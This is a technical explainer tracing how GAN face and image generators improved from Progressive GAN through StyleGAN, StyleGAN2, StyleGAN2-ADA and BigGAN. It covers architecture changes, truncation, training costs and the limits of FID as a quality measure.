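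### Speed, cost and remaining faults

Growing the networks also saved time, because small networks process small images quickly. In a test on a single P100 processor, networks growing to 1024×1024 processed about 6.4 million real images in 96 hours. Karras and colleagues estimated that a network that was full-size from the start would have needed about 520 hours for the same number, making the growing version about 5.4 times as fast.

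This comparison counts images of all sizes equally, and many of the 6.4 million were tiny, so it shows how much faster training processed images, not exactly how much sooner good faces appeared. The paper reports reaching equal quality up to two to six times faster, depending on the final resolution. At 128×128, progressive growing roughly halved the training time.

Training the final model took four days on eight Nvidia V100 processors, or 32 processor-days. The team stopped when they could no longer see any difference between successive stages of training. BEGAN's largest model had used about 10 processor-days on an older chip, for faces with one sixty-fourth as many pixels. A company or a large university laboratory could easily have supplied the processors, so the megapixel faces did not depend on an exceptional amount of computing.

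The megapixel portraits depended on new data. The image collections commonly used in GAN research went no higher than about 480×480 pixels, so Karras and colleagues had to build CelebA-HQ before they could demonstrate their method at full size. Their generated faces scored an FID of 7.30 against it. They also found the closest training images for some of the generated portraits, comparing only the central part of the face, and published them side by side so that readers could check for copying.

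"Progressive Growing of GANs" concluded that there was "a long way to true photorealism", and named two main weaknesses. The model often broke rules specific to the kind of object it was drawing, such as by curving something that should be straight, and the finest texture of the images still needed work. These criticisms covered all the subjects the model could draw, including bedrooms. The paper was more hopeful about the portraits, and suggested that convincing realism might now be within reach.

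## What did StyleGAN and StyleGAN2 change?

Nvidia released StyleGAN in December 2018, fourteen months after Progressive GAN. It redesigned the generator but kept Progressive GAN's discriminator and still grew both networks during training. StyleGAN2 followed in December 2019 and fixed several faults that people had noticed in StyleGAN's images. On FFHQ, the FID fell from 8.04 with Progressive GAN to 4.40 with StyleGAN and 2.84 with StyleGAN2.

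Both papers report the FID after each change, which shows which changes lowered it. Most of StyleGAN's drop came from better training settings rather than the new generator. In StyleGAN2, the fix for StyleGAN's most common visible fault barely changed the score.

### How StyleGAN makes a face

In Progressive GAN, the latent code enters the generator at the first layer and nowhere else. StyleGAN feeds it in at every layer, after transforming it. The generator consists of a mapping network and a synthesis network, and makes a face as follows:

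1. Draw a latent code z of 512 random numbers.
2. The mapping network, which has eight fully connected layers, turns z into another list of 512 numbers, called w.
3. The synthesis network starts from a 4×4 grid of features that is the same for every picture. Training sets the values in this grid.
4. The synthesis network applies 18 convolutional layers, two at each resolution from 4×4 to 1024×1024. After each convolution it adds random noise and then adjusts the features according to a "style" computed from w.
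5. A last layer converts the features into colours.

The mapping network exists because z has a fixed distribution. Each kind of face has to take up a share of z that matches how common it is in the training data. *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* gives the example of a training set with no long-haired men. If one number in z controlled masculinity and another controlled hair length, some codes would produce long-haired men, and the discriminator would learn to reject them. The generator therefore has to distort the relation between z and the two attributes so that no code produces the missing combination. The distribution of w isn't fixed, so the mapping network can leave a gap in w where long-haired men would be and keep the attributes separate.

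To test this, the team measured how well a flat boundary could separate the codes of faces with a given attribute from those of faces without it. Across 40 attributes, the score was 10.78 for z in a traditional generator and 3.79 for w in StyleGAN. Lower is better, so the attributes seem to be less tangled in w.

The styles act through adaptive instance normalization, or AdaIN, which the team borrowed from work on repainting one picture in the manner of another. For the i-th feature map x_i, which holds the values of one feature across the whole image, the operation is

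AdaIN(x_i, y) = y_s,i × (x_i − μ(x_i)) / σ(x_i) + y_b,i

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that map, and the style y supplies a scale y_s,i and an offset y_b,i. Suppose a map has only two values, 2 and 4. Their mean is 3 and their standard deviation is 1, so normalization turns them into −1 and 1. A style with scale 5 and offset 10 then turns these into 5 and 15. A map with values 200 and 400 would also end up as 5 and 15.

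AdaIN erases the original mean and spread of each feature map before applying new ones, so each style affects only one convolution before the next AdaIN operation overrides it. This allows separate control of coarse and fine features, but AdaIN also discards information about how strong each feature was, which turned out to cause problems.

The noise gives the generator a source of random detail. The exact position of each hair or freckle doesn't matter to a viewer if the overall pattern is plausible. A traditional generator has to derive such detail from the latent code, which uses up capacity and often produces repeating patterns. StyleGAN instead adds a fresh grid of random numbers at each layer, with a learned strength for each feature map. Changing the noise moves individual hairs without changing the person's identity or pose. Without any noise, the pictures looked painted. Noise in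 the coarse layers produced large curls of hair, while noise in the fine layers added smaller curls and skin pores.

Because the styles act separately, a user can take some from one face and the rest from another, which the team called style mixing. Copying the styles of the 4×4 and 8×8 layers transfers the pose, face shape, general hairstyle and glasses. The 16×16 and 32×32 layers control smaller facial features and whether the eyes are open, while the layers from 64×64 upwards mainly control the colour scheme and fine texture. To encourage this separation, the team made 90% of the generated training images from two codes, switching between them at a random layer. Pictures mixed from two codes had an FID of 5.11, compared with 8.22 without this training.

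These changes gave users much more control over a face, but users couldn't describe the face they wanted in writing. StyleGAN was still an unconditional generator, so users had to discover how changing its numbers affected the image.

### Truncation

Faces that are rare in the training data tend to come out badly, because the generator has seen few examples like them. Truncation avoids such faces by pulling every code towards the average one:

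w' = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

Here w̄ is the average of w over many random codes, and ψ is usually between 0 and 1. If one number in w is 3 and its average is 1, setting ψ to 0.7 moves it to 2.4. At ψ = 1 nothing changes, and at ψ = 0 every code gives the same average face. Negative values of ψ produce a kind of opposite face, in which attributes such as age, glasses and often gender flip.

Truncation gives up variety in exchange for more reliable pictures. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*, measured the two sides of this trade separately. Precision is roughly the share of generated images that look realistic, and recall is the share of real images that the generator could have produced. The method works as follows:

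1. Run 50,000 real and 50,000 generated images through an image classifier and record the features of each.
2. Around every real image, draw a sphere in the space of features that just reaches its third-nearest real neighbour.
3. Precision is the share of generated images that fall inside at least one of these spheres.
4. For recall, draw the spheres around the generated images and count the real ones that fall inside.

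With full truncation (ψ = 0), StyleGAN had high precision and zero recall. Relaxing the truncation lowered precision and raised recall. *A New Perspective on Precision and Recall for Generative Models* (2025) repeated the experiment with StyleGAN2 and found broadly the same pattern.

Truncation often removes the images that are difficult to generate. When Kynkäänniemi and colleagues ranked StyleGAN faces by realism, the worst often had hats, microphones, varied backgrounds or something in front of the face, while the best had less of this variety. A heavily truncated set of portraits can therefore look excellent partly because it leaves out what the generator draws badly.

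The formula above gives up more variety than necessary to gain precision. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues compared seven methods and generally got the best results by leaving ordinary codes unchanged and moving only the extreme ones to the edge of the permitted region. *Feature Proliferation* (2023), which proposes a method for repairing faults inside StyleGAN2, also reports that truncation gives up too much variety for the precision it gains.

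Because of truncation, the sample faces in the StyleGAN paper also come from a different distribution of images than the FID scores. The team computed every FID without truncation and used ψ = 0.7 in the coarse layers for the page of sample faces. Those faces were an unselected batch, but that setting favours good ones.

### Where StyleGAN's improvement came from

The table shows the FID after each change, with every row keeping the changes above it.

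| Configuration | FFHQ | CelebA-HQ |
|---|---|---|
| Progressive GAN | 8.04 | 7.79 |
| Retuned baseline | 5.25 | 6.11 |
| Mapping network and styles | 4.85 | 5.34 |
| Constant input instead of the latent code | 4.88 | 5.07 |
| Noise at each layer | 4.42 | 5.06 |
| Training with mixed styles | 4.40 | 5.17 |

Retuning the baseline accounted for 2.79 points of the 3.64-point drop in FID on FFHQ, or about 77%. The style-based design accounted for the remaining 0.85.

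The retuning combined several changes. The new baseline enlarged images by blending neighbouring pixels (bilinear resampling) instead of copying them, and smoothed images in a similar way before shrinking them. Growth started at 8×8 pixels instead of 4×4. On FFHQ, the team also went back from the Wasserstein loss to the non-saturating loss of 2014 and added a penalty called R1:

R1 = (γ/2) × E[‖∇D(x)‖²]

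The average is over real images only, and γ, here 10, sets the strength of the penalty. R1 pushes the discriminator's slope at real images towards 0, whereas the earlier gradient penalty pushed it towards 1. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) explains that if the generator already matches the real images perfectly, a discriminator that still has a slope will push it away again, and training will keep oscillating. If the slope is zero, the generator can stay where it is.

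This argument applies only near the solution. In a small test by Huang and colleagues on stacked handwritten digits, training with R1 alone diverged early and became stable only when they also applied the penalty to generated images. R1 worked well in StyleGAN, but it doesn't always make training stable.

With R1, the FID kept improving for longer, so the team extended training from 12 million to 25 million images. The table combines the new loss, the resampling and the extra training in one row, so it doesn't show how much each contributed to the 2.79-point improvement in FID.

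The three-quarters figure may overstate retuning's share of the improvement. Progressive GAN's settings came from work on CelebA-HQ, and FFHQ is larger and more varied, so the starting score of 8.04 may be unusually poor. On CelebA-HQ, where the team kept the old loss, retuning accounts for 64% of the total improvement. The styles might also have accounted for more of the gain if the team had added them before the retuning. It still seems clear that most of the measured gain didn't depend on the style-based generator.

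Part of the remaining improvement didn't depend on the styles either. Putting an eight-layer mapping network in front of a traditional generator improved its FID from 5.25 to 4.87. A style-based generator with no mapping network scored 5.06. Combining the two gave the best score, 4.40 with eight mapping layers, though two layers did almost as well at 4.43.

FID differences of a few hundredths probably mean nothing. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues saw StyleGAN's FID vary by up to 14% in either direction between consecutive training iterations, or about 0.6 at a score of 4.4. The StyleGAN team reported the lowest value from each training run, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

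The StyleGAN paper concluded that the traditional generator was "in every way inferior" to the style-based one. The style-based generator did score better, but a well-tuned traditional generator would have achieved most of the improvement over Progressive GAN.

### Droplets and weight demodulation

Most StyleGAN images contained a small blob that looked like a drop of water. Even when the blob was hard to see in the final image, it was present inside the generator. Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, found that it appeared at around 64×64 pixels, affected every feature map from there on, and grew stronger at higher resolutions. This was puzzling because a discriminator should easily learn to detect such a common fault.

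"Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN" traced the blob to AdaIN. Because AdaIN rescales each feature map separately, it destroys information about how strong the features are relative to one another. The generator can get around this by producing a large spike in one place. For example, a 64×64 map has 4,096 values. If their standard deviation is 1, changing a single value to 640 raises it to about 10. Normalization then divides everything by about 10, which makes the rest of the map ten times weaker than it would be without the spike. By varying the size of the spike, the generator can set the strength of the features everywhere else, but the spike shows up as a blob in the image.

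There is good evidence for this hypothesis. The droplets disappeared completely when the team removed the normalization. In perhaps one image in a thousand, no droplet formed and the picture was severely corrupted, which suggests that the generator had come to depend on the droplet.

The simplest solution would have been to remove the normalization, which had already given Kynkäänniemi and colleagues a better FID. But without normalization, the effects of the styles accumulate from layer to layer, and users lose separate control over coarse and fine features.

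StyleGAN2 instead builds the correction into the weights of each convolution, in two steps. The first, modulation, applies the style by scaling the weights:

w'_ijk = s_i × w_ijk

Here w_ijk is a weight of the convolution (not part of the code w), i is the input feature map, j is the output feature map, k is the position within the filter, and s_i is the scale that the style sets for input i. The second step, demodulation, divides the weights so that the output returns to a standard size:

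w''_ijk = w'_ijk / √(Σ w'_ijk² + ε)

The sum runs over all i and k for a given output j, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. For example, if an output depends on two weights that are both 1, and the style scales them by 3 and 4, the root of the sum of squares is 5, so the final weights are 0.6 and 0.8. The second input still has more influence, but the output doesn't grow.

Demodulation calculates the output's expected spread by assuming that the inputs are independent and have a standard deviation of 1, whereas AdaIN measured the actual spread. Because demodulation doesn't use the actual values, a spike can't change the divisor, and creating one no longer has any benefit. The droplets disappeared, and users kept their control over the styles.

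### Smoother changes between faces

The StyleGAN paper introduced a metric called perceptual path length, which measures how much the picture changes when a latent code moves by a tiny amount. The change is calculated with an image distance fitted to human judgements of similarity. The average over many codes is low if faces change smoothly and high if small steps cause abrupt changes.

Path length was meant to measure how smoothly one face turns into another, but Karras and colleagues noticed that it also correlated with image quality. When they scored individual cat pictures from the original StyleGAN, the cats were mostly well-formed in those with short path lengths and often malformed in those with long ones.

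"Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN", the StyleGAN2 paper, suggests that because training penalises broken images, the generator stretches the region of input codes that gives good images, which is the most direct way to make broken ones rarer. This would squeeze the bad images into small regions, where a tiny step changes the picture greatly. Average quality would improve at first, but the distortion would build up and make later training harder. The paper didn't test this mechanism directly.

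StyleGAN2 adds a penalty that discourages such distortion:

E[(‖J_wᵀ y‖ − a)²]

J_w is the matrix of derivatives that gives how much each pixel changes when each of the 512 numbers in w changes slightly. The vector y is an image of random noise, and a is a running average of the length ‖J_wᵀ y‖ during training. If a small step in one direction changes the picture by 2 units, and an equal step in another direction changes it by 10, the penalty pushes both amounts towards the same value. In theory, the penalty is lowest when equal steps from any code, in any direction, change the image equally.

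For a 1024×1024 colour image, J_w would have about 1.6 billion entries. The team avoided computing it by using the identity J_wᵀ y = ∇_w(g(w) · y), where g(w) is the generated image. The right-hand side needs only one pass of backpropagation, which training already uses to compute gradients. The team also saved time by applying penalties only occasionally. Computing the R1 penalty once every 16 batches did not harm the results.

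The smoother generator is also easier to run in reverse. The team searched for the w and the noise that would reproduce a given picture. For StyleGAN2's own pictures, the search almost always found a near-perfect match, so it's possible to tell whether a face came from a particular copy of the generator. With the original StyleGAN, backgrounds in particular often failed to match. StyleGAN2's reconstructions of training photographs differed clearly from the originals, which is some evidence that it had not stored them.

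### The teeth that stayed still

Progressive growing had made megapixel faces possible, but it also caused errors in the position of eyes and teeth. When a generated head turned to one side, the teeth sometimes stayed aligned with the camera. In animations, eyes and teeth could stay in one place and then jump to another.

Karras and colleagues blamed progressive growing, in which higher-resolution layers are added to the networks during training. At each stage, the newest layers have to produce the finished picture, including its finest detail, and they still produce too much fine detail after the next layers are added. The team found much more of this excess detail in the intermediate layers of the progressively grown generator than in those of StyleGAN2. Features at those layers then tend to stay at particular positions instead of moving smoothly with the face.

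StyleGAN2 trains at full size from the start. Its generator produces a colour image at every resolution, enlarges the smaller ones and adds them all together. This design, called output skips, lets the coarse layers contribute most of the image early in training without changing the network's structure. The discriminator became a residual network, in which each block adds its output to its input and so has to learn only a correction.

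The team chose this pair after testing three generators with three discriminators on FFHQ, all without growing. The original networks had an FID of 4.32, almost the same as the 4.34 they had with growing, but their path length was much worse (265 against 139). Changing only the discriminator to the residual design lowered the FID to 3.58. Adding output skips to the generator then lowered it to 3.31 and cut path length from 269 to 125. Most of the improvement in FID came from the discriminator, which StyleGAN had left unchanged.

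The new generator also let the team measure how much each resolution contributed to the final image. Low resolutions dominated early in training, as in progressive growing. The team expected the 1024×1024 layers to take over later, but they never did, and the faces looked like sharpened 512×512 images. Resolution alone can therefore exaggerate progress, because a generator can output a million pixels with less detail than that many pixels could show.

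The team suspected that the networks were too small and doubled the number of feature maps in the layers from 64×64 upwards. This increased the number of weights in the generator from 25 million to 30 million. The finest layers then contributed much more, and the FID fell to 2.84.

### What the StyleGAN2 ablation measured

The FFHQ results at 1024×1024, again with each row keeping the earlier changes, were as follows.

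| Configuration | FID | Path length | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN | 4.40 | 195.9 | 0.721 | 0.399 |
| Weight demodulation | 4.39 | 173.8 | 0.702 | 0.425 |
| Less frequent penalties | 4.38 | 167.2 | 0.719 | 0.427 |
| Path length penalty | 4.34 | 139.2 | 0.715 | 0.418 |
| No growing, new networks | 3.31 | 116.7 | 0.705 | 0.449 |
| Larger networks | 2.84 | 129.4 | 0.689 | 0.492 |

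The first three changes accounted for only 0.06 of the total 1.56 drop in FID. The new networks lowered it by 1.03 and the larger networks by 0.47. Removing the droplets, which viewers could see in the pictures, lowered it by 0.01.

The new networks may not account for all of the 1.03 improvement. In that row, the team also raised the weight of the R1 penalty from 10 to 100, and they note that the best setting varies a lot between configurations. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues had found that reducing this weight a hundredfold in StyleGAN raised precision, lowered recall and worsened FID. In the last row, the weight was back at 10 and FID still improved, so the new design evidently worked at either setting.

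Precision fell from 0.721 in the first row to 0.689 in the last, while recall rose from 0.399 to 0.492. By these measures, StyleGAN2's main gain was in variety, and the typical untruncated face became slightly less realistic. That conflicts with the visible removal of droplets and the team's view that the images looked better. The conflict may arise because the classifier used to measure precision responds more to texture than to shape. Karras and colleagues also argue that higher recall is generally more useful, since truncation can turn variety into precision but not the reverse.

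A later experiment suggests that the style-based parts were helpful but replaceable, because they compensated for the limits of the older networks and loss function. Huang and colleagues trained StyleGAN2 on FFHQ at 256×256 pixels for 5 million images, counting repeats. Removing all its special features, including some inherited from Progressive GAN, worsened the FID from 7.52 to 12.46. They then changed the loss function and used more modern convolutional blocks, without restoring any of those features, and the FID improved to 7.05. After full training, their model scored 2.75, against 3.78 for StyleGAN2.

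### Equal scores, different pictures

The droplets are one of several cases in which the FID did not reflect a difference that people could see. *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* compares two generators of cat pictures, the original StyleGAN and an early version of StyleGAN2. The early StyleGAN2 produces cat-shaped objects more often, but both generators have an FID of 8.53, and their precision (0.64 and 0.62) and recall (0.28 and 0.29) are nearly the same. Only path length differs clearly, at 924 for StyleGAN and 387 for the early StyleGAN2. The same pattern appears in a pair of car generators that both have an FID of 3.27.

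Face generators with similar FIDs can produce very different images. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues selected four StyleGAN setups with different amounts of training and truncation. Two had almost equal FIDs, but one made high-quality faces with limited variety, while nearly all the other's faces were low quality. The setup with the best FID produced some visibly distorted faces. *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (2018) had earlier shown two CelebA generators with FIDs of 65 and 62 and very different samples, but those scores are so poor that the example is weak evidence about good generators.

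Part of the explanation is that FID relies on an ImageNet classifier. ImageNet has no category for a person or a face, so the classifier's features respond to other things in a portrait. *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* found that the parts of StyleGAN2's portraits with the most influence on the score were, on average, outside the face, where the classifier detected objects such as seat belts and bow ties.

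The same paper tested how far the FID could fall without the pictures improving. Its team generated 250,000 faces with StyleGAN2, adjusted the probability of selecting each one to minimise the FID, and then drew 50,000 of them. The FID dropped from 5.30 to 1.78, but obvious faults were about equally common among the faces with the highest and lowest probabilities. When the team recomputed the distance with CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, it fell by only 4.3%. The experiment shows that a large drop in FID need not be visible. It doesn't show that StyleGAN2's published score was misleading, because nobody had tuned StyleGAN2 in this way.

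Projected FastGAN, a later system whose discriminator uses a network trained on ImageNet, can match StyleGAN2's FID on FFHQ while making more distorted faces. According to the paper, FID is still dependable for following a single training run and for judging small changes to one model, but it may be unreliable for comparing quite different designs or training methods.

The fall from 8.04 to 2.84 is therefore good evidence that the generators improved, but the size of each step is a poor guide to how much more realistic the faces looked. The repair that was perhaps easiest to see barely changed the score, while some of the larger drops may reflect variety or backgrounds more than faces.

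### What the training cost

Training StyleGAN took about a week on eight Nvidia V100 processors. When Nvidia published the code in February 2019, Synced (2019) reported that the company estimated two weeks on four processors and five weeks on one. StyleGAN2 needed nine days on eight processors for FFHQ. Progressive GAN's portraits had taken four days on the same number of processors, which Karras and colleagues later cut to two with faster code. A single training run thus took longer in 2019 than in 2017, but a university laboratory could still have afforded one.

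Developing StyleGAN2 took more than 200 times as much computing as training the final FFHQ model. Karras and colleagues estimated that the whole project used 132 megawatt-hours of electricity and as much computing as a single V100 could do in about 51 years. Initial exploration took about 20 of those years, and more targeted experiments for the paper took nearly 14. The final FFHQ model accounted for 0.23 years and 0.68 megawatt-hours, and anyone with eight processors could retrain it in nine days.

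## How far beyond faces did the gains reach?

As GANs got better at generating faces, they also got better at bedrooms, cars, churches and horses. Each is a narrow domain, and researchers usually trained a separate generator for each. Results were much worse when a single generator had to cover many kinds of subject, and the designs that worked best on faces did especially badly.

### Bedrooms from DCGAN to StyleGAN

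The longest record of scores outside faces is for LSUN's bedroom collection, which has a little over three million photographs. The early scores come from the paper that introduced the FID, for which Heusel and colleagues trained existing GANs on these photographs. The StyleGAN score comes from the StyleGAN paper.

| System | FID on bedrooms | Image size |
|---|---|---|
| DCGAN | 70.4 | probably 64×64 |
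| DCGAN, separate learning rates | 57.5 | probably 64×64 |
| Wasserstein GAN with gradient penalty | 20.5 | 64×64 |
| Wasserstein GAN with gradient penalty, separate learning rates | 9.5 | 64×64 |
| StyleGAN | 2.65 | 256×256 |

The paper's main proposal, "separate learning rates", was to let the generator and the discriminator learn at different speeds. With a single rate, every DCGAN run on bedrooms eventually diverged. For the Wasserstein GAN, separate rates also cut discriminator updates per generator update from five to one. The FID fell by more than half with no change to the networks, so training settings mattered a great deal for bedrooms too.

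The scores in the table aren't strictly comparable. StyleGAN's bedroom images have 16 times as many pixels as the 64×64 ones, and the two models received different amounts of training. But those differences are far too small to explain a fall from 70 to below 3.

Faces were already ahead in 2017. DCGAN had an FID of 12.5 on CelebA's aligned faces and 57.5 on bedrooms, where lower is better. FIDs from different datasets are only loosely comparable, but this gap is large.

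Progressive GAN came between the Wasserstein GANs and StyleGAN. Karras and colleagues ran its ablation on bedrooms as well as faces, both at 128×128 pixels, using the sliced Wasserstein distance. The complete method cut the average distance by 64% on bedrooms (from 11.25 to 4.01) and by 62% on faces. Progressive growing alone cut it by 32% on bedrooms and 54% on faces. The other techniques nearly halved the remaining distance on bedrooms but gave little net benefit on faces.

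The team also generated 256×256 images for all 30 LSUN categories and knew of no earlier results for most of them. They judged the overall quality high, though some categories worked better than others.

### Cars, churches, horses and cats

StyleGAN2 improved on StyleGAN in every LSUN category that Karras and colleagues compared, but by less than it did on faces.

| Subject | Image size | StyleGAN FID | StyleGAN2 FID | Reduction |
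|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (FFHQ) | 1024×1024 | 4.40 | 2.84 | 35% |
| Cars | 512×384 | 3.27 | 2.32 | 29% |
| Cats | 256×256 | 8.53 | 6.93 | 19% |
| Horses | 256×256 | 3.83 | 3.43 | 10% |
| Churches | 256×256 | 4.21 | 3.86 | 8% |

The small changes in FID for horses and churches may understate the visible improvement. Path length, which had tracked well-formed shapes better than FID did, fell from 1,405 to 338 for horses and from 742 to 342 for churches.

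Faces may have gained the most partly because StyleGAN2's design suited them. The team tested nine pairs of generator and discriminator and chose the one with the best FID on faces. On cars, that pair scored 3.19, worse than another pair's 2.66, but its shorter path length there made it a reasonable choice. The path length penalty also left the FID on faces almost unchanged but worsened it on cars from 2.83 to 3.43. The team noted that smoothness and FID seem to conflict on collections less structured than FFHQ.

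Cats had the worst scores, even though the discriminator processed 88 million cat pictures during training (counting repeats), compared with 25 million faces. The StyleGAN paper attributed this to the large variation in pose, zoom and background. A cat might be curled up, stretched out or half hidden, and might fill the frame or only a small corner of it. The generator has to learn how the cat's outline changes in all these cases, as well as what fur looks like.

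### Why aligned faces are easy

Alignment removes most of this variation before training starts by putting the eyes in about the same place in every portrait. A given position in the generator's coarse layers then nearly always produces the same feature, such as the left eye. StyleGAN starts every picture from the same learned grid, which probably works best when the pictures share a layout. Faults were common in the parts of a portrait that do vary freely, such as hats, hands and backgrounds.

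BigGAN, a generator trained on the thousand categories of ImageNet, struggled with unaligned faces, as we would expect if alignment matters this much. Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018), in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*, reported that it generated dogs far more easily than crowds or unaligned human faces. Dogs are common in ImageNet and have distinctive textures, while crowds are rarer and depend more on large-scale structure. Faces were therefore easy for StyleGAN largely because of how researchers prepared the photographs.

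Faces are a demanding test in one respect. Brock and colleagues point out that people are often more sensitive to the details of faces and crowds than to those of other subjects. A slightly wrong eye is more noticeable than a slightly wrong roof, so low FIDs on churches and faces could leave viewers with very different impressions.

### Training on a few thousand images

Face generators also benefited from plentiful data. A good high-resolution GAN typically needed between 100,000 and a million training images, and few subjects have that many suitable photographs. *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (Karras, Aittala and colleagues, 2020) examined what goes wrong with fewer images and proposed a remedy, usually called StyleGAN2-ADA.

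They trained StyleGAN2 on subsets of FFHQ of different sizes, at 256×256 pixels. Every run began the same way, with the FID falling, but it later began to rise, and it did so earlier when there were fewer photographs. They also tested the discriminator on real faces that it had not trained on. As training went on, its scores for these faces moved closer to those for generated ones. It had memorised its training photographs instead of learning what real faces have in common.

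A discriminator in this state was a poor guide for the generator because its gradients had come to depend on only a few features. The generator could produce nonsense everywhere else without a penalty. Using a smaller discriminator didn't prevent the problem and generally made the results worse.

Augmentation is the standard way to prevent memorisation in other areas of deep learning. The training images are altered at random, for example by rotating them or changing their colours, so that the network rarely gets exactly the same image twice. In a GAN, however, the alterations leak into the output. If some of the training portraits are upside down, the generator learns to make upside-down portraits. The survey *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025) describes an earlier attempt to avoid this by training the discriminator to give an image the same score before and after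 an alteration. The generator could then produce altered images without a penalty, so the alterations still leaked.

Adaptive discriminator augmentation (ADA) works differently:

1. Take a batch of images, whether real or generated, on its way to the discriminator.
2. Go through a fixed series of alterations, including flips, rotations, shifts, zooms and colour changes. Apply each one to each image with probability p.
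3. Give the discriminator only the altered images, both when training it and when using its scores to train the generator.
4. Every four batches, measure how much the discriminator is memorising, and move p up or down by a small fixed amount.

A generator can learn to make clean images even when the discriminator almost never receives one. Suppose the only alteration is a rotation by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, chosen with equal probability and applied with probability p = 0.8. Of the real portraits, which all start upright, 20% skip the rotation and another 20% are rotated by 0 degrees. The discriminator therefore receives 40% upright portraits and 20% in each of the other positions. If the generator made sideways faces, 40% of its images would arrive in that sideways position, and the discriminator could detect the difference. The generator can match the real proportions only by making upright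 faces. If p were 1, all four positions would be equally common whatever the generator made, so training would not favor upright faces. In practice, the alterations were unlikely to leak into generated images as long as p stayed below about 0.8.

To measure memorisation, the method checks whether the discriminator classifies recent training photographs as real. It counts each positive raw score, which means "real", as +1 and each negative score as −1, then averages them. The target average is 0.6, or 80% positive scores. A higher average means that the discriminator is overconfident about its training photographs, so the method raises p. This worked better than the best fixed value of p, which tended to be too strong early in training and too weak later.

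Karras and colleagues tested ADA on several small collections. For these, they preferred the kernel inception distance (KID) to FID because the number of images doesn't bias KID. Lower scores are better, and the table shows KID multiplied by 1,000.

| Collection | Training images | KID without ADA | KID with ADA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces from museum artworks | 1,336 | 35.66 | 2.41 |
| Breast tissue under a microscope | 1,944 | 89.76 | 2.88 |
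| Close-ups of dogs | about 5,000 | 9.62 | 1.16 |
| Close-ups of cats | about 5,000 | 1.54 | 0.66 |
| Close-ups of wild animals | about 5,000 | 0.77 | 0.45 |

All these generators started from random weights. With ADA, starting from a trained FFHQ generator instead lowered the score for museum faces to 0.81 and improved the scores for cats and wild animals, but slightly worsened those for breast tissue and dogs. The team thought virtually all the images looked convincing with slight truncation.

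Results on cats support the explanation about framing. StyleGAN2-ADA had an FID of 3.55 on about 5,000 close-ups of cats, while StyleGAN2 had scored 6.93 on LSUN's much larger and more varied cat collection. The comparison is loose because the datasets differ, but cats seem to have been hard to generate mainly when the photos varied in angle and distance.

With only 2,000 FFHQ photographs, ADA's controller pushed p beyond the safe range and the FID began to worsen again. With the full FFHQ collection and its mirror images, 140,000 pictures in total, every type of augmentation did harm. ADA therefore made GANs usable on many additional narrow subjects but didn't improve the best faces. Karras and colleagues described it as a gain in efficiency rather than a fundamentally new capability. Three other research groups independently had the core idea around the same time, so it probably would have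 appeared in 2020 without Nvidia.

### BigGAN and the thousand categories of ImageNet

BigGAN, released in September 2018, was the main attempt to cover many subjects with one generator. It was conditioned on class labels, so a user could pick any of ImageNet's thousand categories but couldn't describe the picture in more detail.

Most of its improvement came from scale. Two other GANs from 2018 had FIDs of 27.62 and 18.65 on ImageNet at 128×128 pixels. Brock and colleagues started with the better one and increased the batch from 256 images to 2,048, which lowered the FID to 12.39. They suspected that larger batches helped because each one covers more of the variety in the data. Making the layers 50% wider lowered the FID to 9.54, and several smaller changes lowered it to 8.51. A deeper version scored 5.7 at 128×128, 6.9 at 256×256 and 7.5 at 512×512, all without truncation.

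With truncation, the deeper version matched the inception score of real ImageNet photographs. This doesn't mean people would have taken its images for photographs. A generator can also score well even if it makes nearly the same picture every time within a category. At 256×256, the deeper version had a recall of only 0.28.

BigGAN required far more hardware to train than the face generator StyleGAN, which needed eight graphics processors for about a week. Most BigGAN models took one to two days on Google's TPU v3 processors, using 128 cores for the smallest images and 512 for the largest. The chips are too different for an exact comparison, but few university laboratories could have trained BigGAN at full scale.

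Training was also unstable. After a long period of improvement, image quality would fall from its best to its worst within a few hundred steps, so the team kept a copy of the network from just before the collapse. The R1 penalty, which helped on faces, prevented the collapse at the strength StyleGAN used on FFHQ, but it cut the inception score on varied images by 45%.

BigGAN's discriminator memorised its training data as well, although ImageNet has more than a million photographs. It classified over 98% of the training images correctly, but only 50–55% of real images that it had not trained on, about the rate expected from guessing. The generator apparently did not copy the photographs, since the training images closest to its samples looked clearly different.

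Its typical failures differed from those of face generators. Partly trained models showed what the team called class leakage, in which an image of one category has features of another. The model also had persistent trouble with large-scale structure, especially at higher resolutions, so an image could have convincing fur or foliage and still show an impossible object.

Brock and colleagues also trained GANs on a much broader collection of 292 million images with 8,500 labels. Enlarging the network lowered the FID on this collection from 23.48 to 13.75, although the same enlargement had not helped on ImageNet. Real images scored 1.94, and all three scores used a different classifier from the usual one. Training stayed stable for hundreds of thousands of steps. These results suggest that GANs had not reached their limit on varied images in 2018 and that more data and larger networks would have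 helped.

### StyleGAN designs on ImageNet

StyleGAN produced better faces and offered finer control, but it did poorly when trained on ImageNet. *StyleGAN-XL* (Sauer, Schwarz and Geiger, 2022) lists an FID of 49.20 for StyleGAN2 at 256×256 pixels, compared with 6.95 for BigGAN. The StyleGAN2 figure comes from another group's experiment, so the two models may have differed in training time or use of labels as well as in design. Even so, a sevenfold gap is hard to dismiss, especially since the same design scored below 4 on faces, cars, churches and horses.

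Earlier researchers had suspected that the style-based generator was too restrictive for such varied images. Sauer and colleagues tested this with StyleGAN3, a 2021 successor, at 128×128 pixels. With a fixed training budget, it scored an FID of 53.57. They lowered this to 22.98 by shortening the latent code from 512 numbers to 64 and giving the discriminator features from a network already trained to classify images. Further changes brought the FID to 12.24, and a larger, fully trained version reached 2.30 at 256×256.

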